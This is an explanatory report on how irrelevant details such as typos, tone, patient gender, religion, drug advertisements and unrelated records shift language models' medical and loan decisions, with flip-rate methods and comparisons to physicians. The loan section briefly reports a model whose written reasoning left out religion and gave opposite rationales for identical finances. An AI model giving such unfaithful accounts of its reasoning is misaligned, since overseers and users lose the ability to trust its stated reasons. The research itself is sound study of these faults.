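# Why irrelevant details can change an AI model's decision, and what that means for AI prescribing

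## What counts as an irrelevant detail, and how a language model reaches a decision

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now ask them to decide things such as whether a loan applicant should get the money or a patient should see a doctor. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, health care facilities already use language models to draft clinical notes and sort patient messages. Details that should not matter, such as a typing error, an emotional tone or an unrelated sentence placed before the case, sometimes change a model's decision. Researchers have studied these shifts under several names, including brittleness, prompt sensitivity, distraction and bias. In this report, an irrelevant detail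 is any part of the input that should not affect the decision, given what the decision is for.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on patient messages. In one message, a 51-year-old woman with stage IIIB melanoma, who began immunotherapy a month ago, writes that she has developed a rash on her arms and legs. She asks whether the treatment is causing it or she should worry about something else. In a second version, a script has inserted or replaced letters at about 3% of positions, so that the rash has appeared "over the pastV feWw days". Suppose a model tells her to come in when it gets the clean version and to look after the rash at home when it gets the other. Her diagnosis, drugs and question are the same in both, so one of the two recommendations must be wrong, and a test that used only clean messages could miss the problem. Across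 the experiment, typos changed the models' answers about self-care roughly 7 percentage points more often than repeating the unaltered message did.

### Three kinds of irrelevant detail

Some details carry no information at all. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put the word "Promotion" in front of a question about what colour mangoes are inside. The models then gave "Promotion" a higher probability as the next word of the answer than they had without it. This is contextual entrainment, a language model's tendency to give higher probability to any token (a word or piece of a word) already in its input.

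Other details did predict the answer in training but will not in use. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to one particular scanner, and that scanner leaves a faint mark on every image, a model that learns from those images can score well by recognising the scanner. It will then fail at a hospital with different equipment. The link between scanner and illness is a spurious correlation, a statistical link in the training data that need not hold elsewhere, and a rule that relies on it is a shortcut. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small involuntary movements by the person asking. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

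Other details may well be predictive but must not influence the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model approved one application and rejected the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Religion could conceivably correlate with repayment in some population, so excluding it is a judgement about what a lender may do. Arcuschin and colleagues leave open whether any given factor is inappropriate, because that depends on the context.

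These differences affect what could fix the problem. Data from more hospitals would show that the scanner is an unreliable predictor. More lending data might only confirm that religion predicts repayment, so someone has to decide that it shouldn't be used. "Promotion" never carried any information about mangoes, so its effect probably comes from how models handle text in general, not from a pattern they learned about fruit.

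### Relevance depends on the task

A patient's sex matters little for most rashes but a great deal for abdominal pain, which pregnancy may cause. Experimenters can filter out cases where sex is likely to matter. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped every case that mentioned pregnancy, sex-specific anatomy, hormones or similar terms before swapping the gender of the remaining patients.

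It is harder to tell when tone matters, because no list of words can determine that. One message in the 2025 experiment, a post from a Reddit medical forum, describes a 21-year-old who passed out while putting in an earring, stiffened and convulsed, and woke with sudden intense anxiety, exhaustion and crying. A neurologist would want to know about that anxiety. One standard rewrite in this field adds hedges like "maybe" and "sort of" to make a patient sound unsure, and in a case like this the added uncertainty could plausibly change the clinical picture.

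Garbled typing is ambiguous too. Most typos mean nothing, and Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, cites an estimate that roughly 14% of health searches contain them. But Joshi also notes that people often make typos when stressed, sick or rushed, and that users of health tools are frequently tired, ill or cognitively impaired. If someone who normally writes clearly sends a scrambled message about a sudden headache, the scrambling may be the most important detail. A model that ignored it would pass a test of robustness to typos but might miss a stroke. The typos in the melanoma message are irrelevant because a script inserted them at random, which means they cannot reflect anything about the patient.

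Some sentences that lack the answer to a question matter more than others. Niu and colleagues use the example of asking which continent Greece is on. Neither "Japan is in Asia" nor "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" answers the question, but the sentence about Japan supplies a plausible wrong answer. Such a sentence can also help. One model's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the primary language of Russia came first, the top continuations shifted to "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence contained no information about Argentina, but it indicated that the answer should be the name of a language.

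One partial solution is to let physicians decide whether a detail is irrelevant. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. They concede that this does not prove the two versions are clinically equivalent, since a yes-or-no recommendation can stay the same despite a real change in the case.

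### Invariance and the flip rate

Once experimenters have settled that a detail is irrelevant, the requirement on the model is short. Let x be the original input, x′ the same input with only the detail changed, and f the function that takes an input to the model's decision. The model has the property of invariance to that detail if, for every such pair,

f(x) = f(x′)

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, from x to x′, that leaves the facts relevant to the decision the same. The output of f is the model's decision, not the wording of its reply. Because that wording varies almost every time, Gourabathina and colleagues used a second model in the melanoma experiment to reduce each reply to yes or no on three questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needs a test, referral or other resource. A model can be invariant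 without being useful or right, for example if it sends every patient to the emergency department.

Real models fall short of invariance by degrees, and the usual measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the decision:

flip rate = (number of pairs with f(x) ≠ f(x′)) ÷ (number of pairs)

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compute the same quantity under another name, by coding yes as 1 and no as 0 and averaging the absolute difference within each pair. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) calculates a separate flip rate for each strength of perturbation. This helps when comparing studies, because they can use very different strengths. Joshi's typo settings ranged from 10% to 50% of characters, compared with 3% in the melanoma message.

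A raw flip rate means little by itself, because the same message can produce "come in" on one run and "stay home" on the next. This run-to-run variation occurs because models usually pick each token partly at random. Turning the randomness off reduces the variation but doesn't always eliminate it. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks still changed outcome between reruns, depending on the model service. Rounding is one likely reason. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) shows that the text a model generates can change with the number of requests the hardware processes together, or with the precision of its arithmetic.

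A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model answers "come in" with probability 0.9 on each of 1,000 clean messages. Ask everything twice, and the two answers will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or on about 180 messages. An experimenter who sent the clean version once and the misspelled version once would therefore report a flip rate of 18% even if typos did nothing. Now suppose that typos lower the probability of "come in" to 0.8. The flip rate becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, of which the typos account for only 8 points. Asking three times and taking the majority answer, as in *Sense and Sensitivity*, removes much of the noise:

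| Comparison | One answer per message | Majority of three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version against itself | 18.0% | 5.4% |
| Clean version against typos | 26.0% | 12.6% |
| Difference | 8.0 points | 7.2 points |

Subtraction can still miss a large effect. If the model chooses each of two answers half the time on the clean messages, single answers to the clean and typo versions will disagree half the time whatever the typos do, and the difference will be zero. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) defines a flip as a change in the most common answer over repeated samples of each version, which avoids most of this problem but requires more runs. In practice, the effect can be much larger than the noise. In a test of moral choices about triage, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that attempts to influence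 the models shifted their choices by 15.0 points on average, compared with 1.1 points between identical reruns.

Noise alone should turn about as many approvals into rejections as the reverse, so another check is to compare the number of flips in each direction. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports flips in 194 of 6,734 pairs after a change in narrative content, 88 towards approval and 106 towards denial, which is little sign that the change systematically favoured either outcome. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same logic in the loan experiment, where they took one answer per version and counted a factor as an influence only if significantly more flips went one way than the other. This method will miss a detail that helps some applicants and hurts as many others.

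A stricter test compares the detail's effect with that of a harmless rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies this test to the MedPerturb cases and finds that some effects are larger than the variation from asking again but no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. *Framing Matters* (2026) subtracts the rate at which paraphrasing alone flips the decision. Telling a story in value-laden terms raised the flip rate about 21 points above that baseline, while telling it more vividly did not raise it. The paraphrase test is the right one for a claim that a model responds to anxiety in particular. But an effect no larger than a paraphrase's is still a problem for the patient, because a paraphrase is itself an irrelevant detail.

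### From tokens to a decision

Before a model processes a message, software splits it into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A typo can change the tokens, since "feWw" splits differently from "few". The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each position in the text, a head calculates how much weight to give each earlier token and adds a weighted mix of their information to that position. No separate step removes irrelevant details first, so information from a stray word or a sentence about religion can reach the position where the model produces its answer if the heads give it any weight.

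At the last position the model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the token with the highest logit approaches 1. The melanoma experiment used a temperature of 0.7.

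The decision margin, the difference in logits between the model's first choice and the runner-up, matters most for flips. With two serious candidates and T = 1, a margin of m gives the first choice a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m)). The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 in the invented example correspond to margins of about 2.2 and 1.4, so the typos reduced the margin by about 0.8. The same reduction from a margin of 6 lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 99.5%, but from a margin of 0.5 it lowers the probability from 62% to 43%, and the runner-up wins. Flips are therefore most common in cases that are close for the model, and these may not be close for a physician. A flip rate depends on how many close calls the test contains as well as on how sensitive the model is.

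Many current models write out their reasoning, also called chain of thought, before giving a decision. They produce it one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. An irrelevant detail can therefore change a single word early on, and the rest of the reasoning then follows from the altered text. By the time the model states its decision, it may strongly favor one option with the detail and the opposite option without it.

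Arcuschin and colleagues treat a model's written reasoning as another output, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its decision. Religion never appeared as a factor in the reasoning for their pair of loan applications. The reasoning for one applicant described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the reasoning for the other described the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness.

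## Experiments that change one detail in a medical case

The most direct way to test whether a detail affects a model is to write a medical case twice, with and without the detail, and compare the decisions. This design suits models better than people. A physician who reads both versions in an afternoon will remember the first answer, so researchers usually have to give the versions to different physicians and compare averages. A model that receives each version in a separate conversation has no memory of the other. Any difference beyond run-to-run variation comes from the detail or from something that changed along with it.

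The main difficulty with these experiments is that other things can change along with the detail. A script can insert stray letters without altering the rest of a message, but a language model that rewrites the message in a more dramatic tone may also lengthen it, exaggerate a symptom or drop a date. Researchers can check a sample of rewrites by hand, but it is hard to separate the effect of a small unintended change from the effect of the tone. The choice of cases also matters, because almost any model would look stable if it were tested only on obvious emergencies.

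### Typos, capital letters and tone

The melanoma message with the typing errors comes from an experiment that tested nine changes. Gourabathina and colleagues took 61 questions from cancer patients, attached to patient summaries generated by GPT-4, and 147 posts from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum for health questions. They left out conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. Scripts added typos, extra white space or exclamation marks, or put the whole message in lower or upper case. For the other four changes, the researchers used Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to swap the patient's gender, remove gender markers, make the patient sound unsure, or make the language more "colorful", meaning dramatic or exaggerated.

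GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered every version three times. The table gives the results for one question, whether the patient can manage at home. Each figure is in percentage points above run-to-run variation. The third column covers only answers that moved towards self-care, and the last covers the moves that were mistakes according to clinicians' answers.

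| Change to the message | Any change of answer | Change towards self-care | Wrong change towards self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
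| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Colorful language had the largest effect in every column. It also made the messages 10% to 15% longer, so added content may explain some of the effect. The nine changes had smaller effects on the other two questions, moving the advice on whether to come in by 0.9 to 5.4 points and the advice on tests, referrals and other resources by 0.3 to 6.9 points.

The main finding is that models told more patients to look after themselves, but not every alteration clearly had this effect. Typos and lower case changed answers about equally often, but lower case moved patients towards self-care about five times as often. For typos, the excess in that direction was too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the extra changes probably went towards more care. The results therefore don't support saying that messy writing in general makes models dismissive. Gourabathina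 and colleagues don't say this either. They set out to show that answers change, and don't claim that any given alteration will reliably push them one way.

Overall accuracy did not change even though wrong advice to stay at home became more common, so other kinds of mistakes must have become rarer by about the same amount. A hospital that compared only the accuracy scores for clean and messy messages would miss this change, which matters because needless visits and missed illnesses have very different consequences.

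The same team also tested diagnosis in a setting closer to a chat. They used 1,333 cases, mostly from questions for the US medical licensing exam, and in some runs another AI program played the patient. Each of seven alterations lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 9.1 points, whether the model read the case as a written summary or gathered it through conversation. This effect is larger and more worrying than the one on advice, but it is strangely similar across the alterations. Swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy by 7.4 to 7.7 points and putting the text in lower case lowered it by 6.3 to 7.7, with no obvious reason why such different changes should have such similar effects. Part of the loss may come from something all the altered versions had in common.

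### The larger effect on women

Gourabathina and colleagues found that the alterations hurt female patients more. Under most alterations, the models changed their advice about whether to come in more often for women than for men. They also withdrew recommendations for a visit more often for women, and were more often wrong to do so. Their self-care advice varied more for men, but they wrongly told more women than men to manage at home. After the script added white space, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men.

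The gap between women and men is weaker evidence than the effect of white space. The white-space test changes one detail in the same message, but the women and men were different people with different complaints, so the women's messages may have included more borderline cases. The sample is also small for comparing the sexes. Four models were asked three times each, but their answers cover only roughly 140 messages from women and men combined, because clinicians' answers existed for about 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit posts.

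Swapping the gender in a message avoids the problem because the complaint stays the same, and the swap did change the advice. The researchers also removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and again found worse results for patients the models guessed were women. This suggests that deleting "female, 55" from a message may not stop gender from affecting the advice. But this result has the same problem, because a model has to base its guess on the complaint and the writing style, which could affect the advice directly.

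Llama-3-8B wrote four of the nine rewrites, was one of the four models tested, and coded all four models' replies as yes or no. The researchers checked samples of its work by hand and list their reliance on it as a limitation. Since it coded replies to both the clean and altered versions, random misreadings should mostly cancel when the baseline is subtracted. It would be a bigger problem if tone affected its coding, because colorful messages may draw differently worded replies. The models are also old by now, and the systems of late 2026 may not respond to capital letters in the same way.

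### Irrelevant records

Researchers added irrelevant details to other kinds of problems before they tried this with medical cases. For example, an arithmetic question might ask how many apples Ana has left after giving away three of her ten, and also mention that her brother is seven years old. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study from 2023, in which Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant context could distract models from problems they could otherwise solve. Those models are several generations behind current ones, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

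In medicine, the nearest equivalent to Ana's brother is an old report unrelated to the current complaint. Hospital systems increasingly add a patient's past records to a model's input automatically, and some of those records will be useless. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chest X-rays from a public hospital database. The models received an X-ray with the accompanying text and had to call it normal or abnormal. The study then added up to five earlier reports about other parts of the body, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan.

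The strongest models' accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5's fell from 86% with no added history to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. The negative flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, never rose above 2.8% for GPT-5 or 1.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, however many reports the researchers added.

Weaker models did much worse. Among open models, LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66% with five irrelevant reports, and Janus-Pro fell from 70% to as low as 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on a set that was half normal and half abnormal. At worst, 21% of Janus-Pro's correct answers became wrong. Medical training did not reliably prevent these drops. Google's MedGemma fell only from 84% to 80%, but its successor, MedGemma 1.5, fell from 85% to 71%.

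Restrepo and colleagues conclude that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative. That describes Janus-Pro better than it describes GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which seem to mostly ignore a knee report when reading a chest image. The two frontier models' answers also changed little when the researchers phrased the instructions in four equivalent ways. In the tests with added history, agreement between the four sets of answers was 0.95 for GPT-5, 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.23 for LLaVA 1.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

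The same experiment included a test that every model failed. The researchers replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis and left the X-ray unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. Replacing the image and keeping the text lowered each model's accuracy by only one point. This test did not involve an irrelevant detail, because the text that accompanies an X-ray is normally excellent evidence. Both models scored 83% from the text alone, against 67% and 68% from the image alone, so they had good reason to rely on the text. They failed because they read X-rays poorly and did not notice the contradiction. A model that ignored irrelevant knee reports could still have these problems.

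The evidence on irrelevant history also has limits. The added reports were synthetic, and probably tidier than a real record built up over twenty years. Staying consistent is also easy when the only choices are normal and abnormal. A knee report gives a model no reason to prefer either answer about a chest, but an outdated note about the heart might give it one.

### Case numbers and caregivers

Gibson and colleagues compared a meaningless detail with meaningful ones in one experiment. They asked four recent models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, to choose between two patients who needed the same medical resource. In the mild version, both patients would eventually get treatment, and the models chose who should go first. In the severe version, only one treatment slot remained. The researchers told the models to focus on clinical considerations such as the chance of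 success, and each model expressed its choice as a probability for each patient.

The two patients had nearly equal expected benefits. Treatment had an 85% chance of success for Person A and 82.5% for Person B, and if it succeeded, either would gain about 20 quality-adjusted life years, a unit that counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. The expected gain was therefore 0.85 × 20 = 17 for Person A and 0.825 × 20 = 16.5 for Person B. After the model answered, the researchers asked again with one extra sentence that contrasted the two people, such as one describing Person B as a primary caregiver. They tested eight such attributes and ran each combination 20 times.

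Three controls tested whether asking again would change the answer. The researchers told the model whether each patient's case number was odd or even, told it that there was no further clinical information, or repeated the question word for word. None produced a statistically significant shift.

Social details did change the models' choices. The models shifted towards Person B, the slightly weaker clinical candidate, when that person was a caregiver, a parent or from a lower-income background. They tended to shift away when Person B was the older of the two. Sex made no meaningful difference in any of the four models, and the results for veterans and for first-generation status were mixed. To check that the models were not just favoring whoever came second, the researchers also attached the favorable description to Person A. The models then tended to shift towards Person A.

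Loaded wording increased the effect in some cases. When the researchers replaced a neutral phrase like "lower-income background" with a contrast between privilege and disadvantage, GPT-5-mini switched to Person B in nearly every run, and GPT-5.2 switched about twice as often as it had with the neutral phrase. For caregivers, loaded wording made little difference to the average shift.

The effect of the extra sentence depended a lot on whether it came in the same conversation as the model's first answer. When the researchers put the question and the sentence together in a fresh conversation, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5 typically did not shift towards the socially favored patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash, however, often shifted more without its earlier answer in the conversation. The two procedures gave significantly different results in 16 of the 32 combinations of model and attribute.

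So for three of the four models, the standard version of the one-detail experiment would have found little. Gibson and colleagues suggest that a follow-up message carries a hint. People don't normally repeat a question and add a fact unless they think the fact matters, so a model that has learned from human conversation may treat the added fact as important. This would explain why loaded wording tends to strengthen the effect, since it hints at a preferred answer. The case numbers also arrived in a follow-up but had no effect, which complicates the explanation a little. But an odd number doesn't indicate which patient the user might prefer, so even a model that responds to hints would have had no reason to favor either patient.

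The result for case numbers is only partly reassuring, because the researchers measured the average shift in probability, and changes in opposite directions could cancel out. The typo experiment was a stricter test because it counted every change of answer, whatever its direction. The controls do show that the caregiver effect isn't just a shift that any added sentence would cause.

Caregiving was irrelevant in this task because the instructions limited the decision to clinical factors. Whether it should be irrelevant in general is debatable. Many people would let it break a tie between two patients, and here the gap in expected benefit was half a year out of 17. The shifts also shrank as the clinical difference grew. They were smaller when Person B's chance of success was 78.75%, and the researchers saw no meaningful shift when it was 60%, a gap of five expected years. As in the X-ray experiment,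 an extra sentence did not overturn the models' decisions in clear cases.

### Labels for income and identity

The allocation scenarios were brief and artificial, but a larger experiment from Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York, used emergency department cases. According to *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* in Becker's Hospital Review, the team gave nine language models 1,000 cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic profile. The models produced 1.7 million recommendations, or about six from each model for each version of a case. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

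The profile sometimes changed how urgent the models rated a patient's case, which tests they ordered and which treatment they proposed. For example, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some groups. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the profile affected every model.

Becker's also reports that the changes were occasional. With 1.7 million recommendations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of each difference matters more than its significance. A six- or sevenfold difference is large, but it may affect few patients if the model rarely recommends a psychiatric assessment for that type of case.

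Some of these details also have legitimate uses. A doctor who knows that a patient has little money may prescribe a cheaper drug or make sure that follow-up is affordable. Ordering fewer tests for the same chest pain because the patient is poor is much harder to defend. Comparing 32 profiles measures both kinds of difference but doesn't separate them, so someone has to review the recommendations and decide which changes a good physician would also make.

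### Drug advertisements

An advertisement placed before a medical case contains nothing about the patient. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested the effect of such advertisements on 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their paper, "Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence: A controlled study" (title as given in UA.News' *Study*), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The models received cases prepared by physicians, each either alone or directly after a clearly labeled advertisement for a real drug. The advertisement described the drug but did not tell the model to recommend it, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

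Four experiments covered 33 scenarios and produced 258,559 responses. In the main comparison, the model had to recommend one of four named drugs. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that the model chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advertisement and 35.0% without it. In four combinations of model and scenario, the advertisement raised that rate from 0% to 100%.

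The difference of nearly 13 points is net of any answers that the advertisements moved away from the drug. If there were none, about one in five of the answers that would have gone to a competitor went to the advertised drug instead (12.6 ÷ 65). If there were some, that share was higher. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain much of the difference, since each pairing of model and scenario had about 650 responses on average.

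The advertisement did not clearly change the models' choices when the advertised drug was suboptimal, or how often they endorsed advertised supplements (HealthDay, 2026). It affected only choices among reasonable treatments, where the model's decision margin is also likely to be small. Omar said he was surprised by "how reasonable the answers often appeared" (HealthDay, 2026). A reviewer who marks each answer as acceptable or unacceptable would find nothing wrong with the answers given with or without the advertisement.

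The size of the shift varied greatly by developer. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* notes that in an earlier public version of the paper, Google's models shifted the most, OpenAI's less, and Anthropic's comparatively little. Inc. Russia reports average shifts of 29.8 points for Google, 10.9 for OpenAI and about 2 for Anthropic. This means language models don't inevitably react strongly to advertising.

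The results don't show what the least affected models do differently. Their developer may have trained them to distrust promotional text, or they may have firmer preferences among the four drugs, which would leave fewer near-ties that an advertisement could change. Distrust of advertising should also protect a model choosing among new drugs, but firm preferences would protect it only if it had them about those drugs too. The ranking of developers could change with other scenarios or newer models, so it isn't a sound basis for choosing a medical chatbot.

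It is also unclear whether anything in the advertisements persuaded the models. Contextual entrainment alone would make a drug's name more likely in the output once it had appeared in the input, and comparing an advertisement with no advertisement can't separate the two causes. Testing a neutral paragraph about the same drug, or an advertisement for it with the claims removed, would help. HealthDay reports that models that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims in their written answers, while other answers contained 19.4%. The difference may reflect persuasion, but some overlap would appear even if the model had chosen the drug for other reasons, because it is difficult to justify choosing a drug without listing its merits, which an advertisement also lists. The models acknowledged the advertisement in only 29.9% of a set of written answers, which makes the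 cause even harder to establish.

### False claims in a hospital note

Whether a model accepts a statement can also depend on where the statement appears. In another experiment from Omar's group, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, the added material was false medical information. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) carries a summary of the Reuters report on it. Errors in realistic discharge notes, the summaries hospitals write when a patient leaves, misled the models more easily than mistakes from social media conversations did. The 47% in the headline is the error rate for the fake notes.

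Reuters reports that the experiment covered 20 open and proprietary models, but Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine leading models and more than a million prompts. Either number of models is enough to rule out a quirk of a single system.

This experiment is further from a pure one-detail design than the others. The false claim is itself relevant to the case, like the mismatched text in the X-ray test, and the detail of interest is the setting in which it appears. The models' response to the setting is partly sensible, because a discharge note is usually more reliable than a Reddit post, and a model that gave both the same weight would usually perform worse. A model should still be able to recognize a dangerous instruction in a note that looks professional. Errors in discharge notes may also differ from those on social media, and some of the gap could exist because a small error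 in a hospital note is harder to spot than a popular health myth, whatever the setting.

A clearly labeled advertisement did not get models to recommend a drug that was plainly the worse choice, but models often did not challenge a false statement in an official-looking note. The tasks were too different to compare the numbers directly. Still, a test that used only advertisements could overstate how well a model resists bad information from more respectable sources.

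### How often these details occur, and whether they harm patients

A flip rate applies only to cases that contain the detail, which the researchers added deliberately. To estimate how many decisions would change in use, we have to multiply the flip rate by how often the detail occurs. Joshi estimates that about 14% of health searches contain typos. If the same share of messages contain them, and typos alter the self-care advice in 7% of those messages, then they alter it in 0.14 × 0.07, or about 1%, of all messages. For a service with a million messages a month, that would mean about 10,000 changed answers. This is a rough guess, because the frequency comes from search engines, the effect comes from old models, and the typos in real searches may be milder or worse than the random letters in the experiment.

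We can't tell whether the results for dramatic or anxious language apply to real patients, because a model wrote the test messages by imitating such patients, and real ones may write differently. One patient may also combine several details that the researchers tested separately. For example, a hurried message can have typos, no capital letters and three exclamation marks. The effects of these details might add up, or the first detail might cause most of the combined effect.

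Advertisements for prescription drugs appear to be rare in at least one place where people ask an AI about their health. *Pharma in Google AI Mode*, by the ad-tracking company Adthena, examined 50,000 US advertisements shown in Google's AI search in August 2026. The sample included advertisements for Vicks and other over-the-counter brands, but none from a major drug company or leading prescription brand. In the second quarter, only 0.38% of Google's AI results for healthcare queries carried any advertisement. A company's count for a single month could soon be out of date.

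An advertisement on the screen may also never reach the model. In the experiment, the advertisement was part of the input, directly before the case. A chatbot's owner can instead display one next to an answer the model has already written, where it can influence the reader but not the recommendation. Inc. Russia similarly notes that the researchers tested how models react under controlled conditions, not the advertising systems of commercial chatbots. A model that searches the web could still take in promotional text from the pages it reads, and a count of advertisements on the screen would not include that text.

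It is even harder to conclude from a changed answer that a patient would be harmed. Some changes are improvements, because the answer to the clean message was wrong. The typo experiment counted an answer as a mistake if it disagreed with a clinician's, and nobody checked whether patients who should have come in got worse at home. ConsumerAffairs notes that the drug advertising study did not determine whether the altered recommendations changed prescriptions, spending or health. If two drugs work equally well, the main harm of switching may be a higher bill or a side effect that the patient would otherwise have avoided.

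The risk depends largely on who reads the model's answer. Inc. Russia cites a November 2026 survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, in which 85% of 3,379 American physicians used AI at work at least once a week and two thirds regularly checked its medical information. A physician who checks may well catch a false claim from a discharge note, or advice to stay at home with an alarming rash. Checking is less likely to catch an acceptable drug that the model would not have chosen without the advertisement. Patients who ask a chatbot on their own have no physician to catch even the first kind of mistake, and their own typos and tone become part of the input.

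## Comparisons with physicians

A changed answer counts against a model only if nothing in the message justified the change. In most of the experiments above, the researchers made that judgment themselves. Showing physicians the original and rewritten messages can test it. If the physicians also change their advice, the rewrite may have altered the clinical picture, and the model may have been right to change its answer.

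A physician baseline is also a fairer standard than perfect invariance, because irrelevant details sway physicians too, and a patient who doesn't consult a model will often consult a physician. But different physicians read the two versions, so the baseline mixes ordinary disagreement between physicians with the effect of the rewrite.

### Ten physicians and five models

For *Sense and Sensitivity*, released in September 2026, Gourabathina and colleagues collected 1,954 cases from Reddit posts, cancer patients' messages, exam questions and a test of clinical judgment. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote them with the patient's gender swapped or removed. It also rewrote the Reddit posts and cancer messages in more colorful or more uncertain language. The originals and rewrites together made 6,232 scenarios. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience read 2,454 of them and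 supplied 7,356 annotations, three per scenario. The physicians and five models answered the same three questions as in the melanoma experiment: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they should get tests or other resources.

The rewrites were mild. GPT-4o's instructions allowed one or two intensifiers per sentence and gave the example of changing "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" to "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of the three physicians who had read the unaltered case.

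| | All unaltered cases | Reddit posts, unaltered | Reddit posts, colorful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 88.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 85.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 86.1% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 73.2% | 61.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 69.5% | 64.2% |

GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the physicians on unaltered cases, but it lost 10.11 points under colorful language across the Reddit posts and cancer messages, while the physicians lost about 5. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive than physicians to gender and tone. That conclusion fits GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek better than Llama and MedGemma, which each lost 5.3 points on the colorful Reddit posts, almost the same as the physicians. However, Llama did worse than the physicians under uncertain language.

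The physicians' own loss is hard to interpret because of the scoring. Each physician's vote on an unaltered case helped set the answer it was scored against, while the altered cases were answered by other physicians, whose votes had not. Suppose every physician independently gives the usual answer 90% of the time. Their votes would match their own panel's majority 91% of the time but another panel's majority only about 88% of the time, a loss of 3 points even if altering the cases had no effect. So physicians may be steadier than their 5-point loss suggests, and GPT-4o's narrow lead on unaltered cases is a bit more impressive than it looks.

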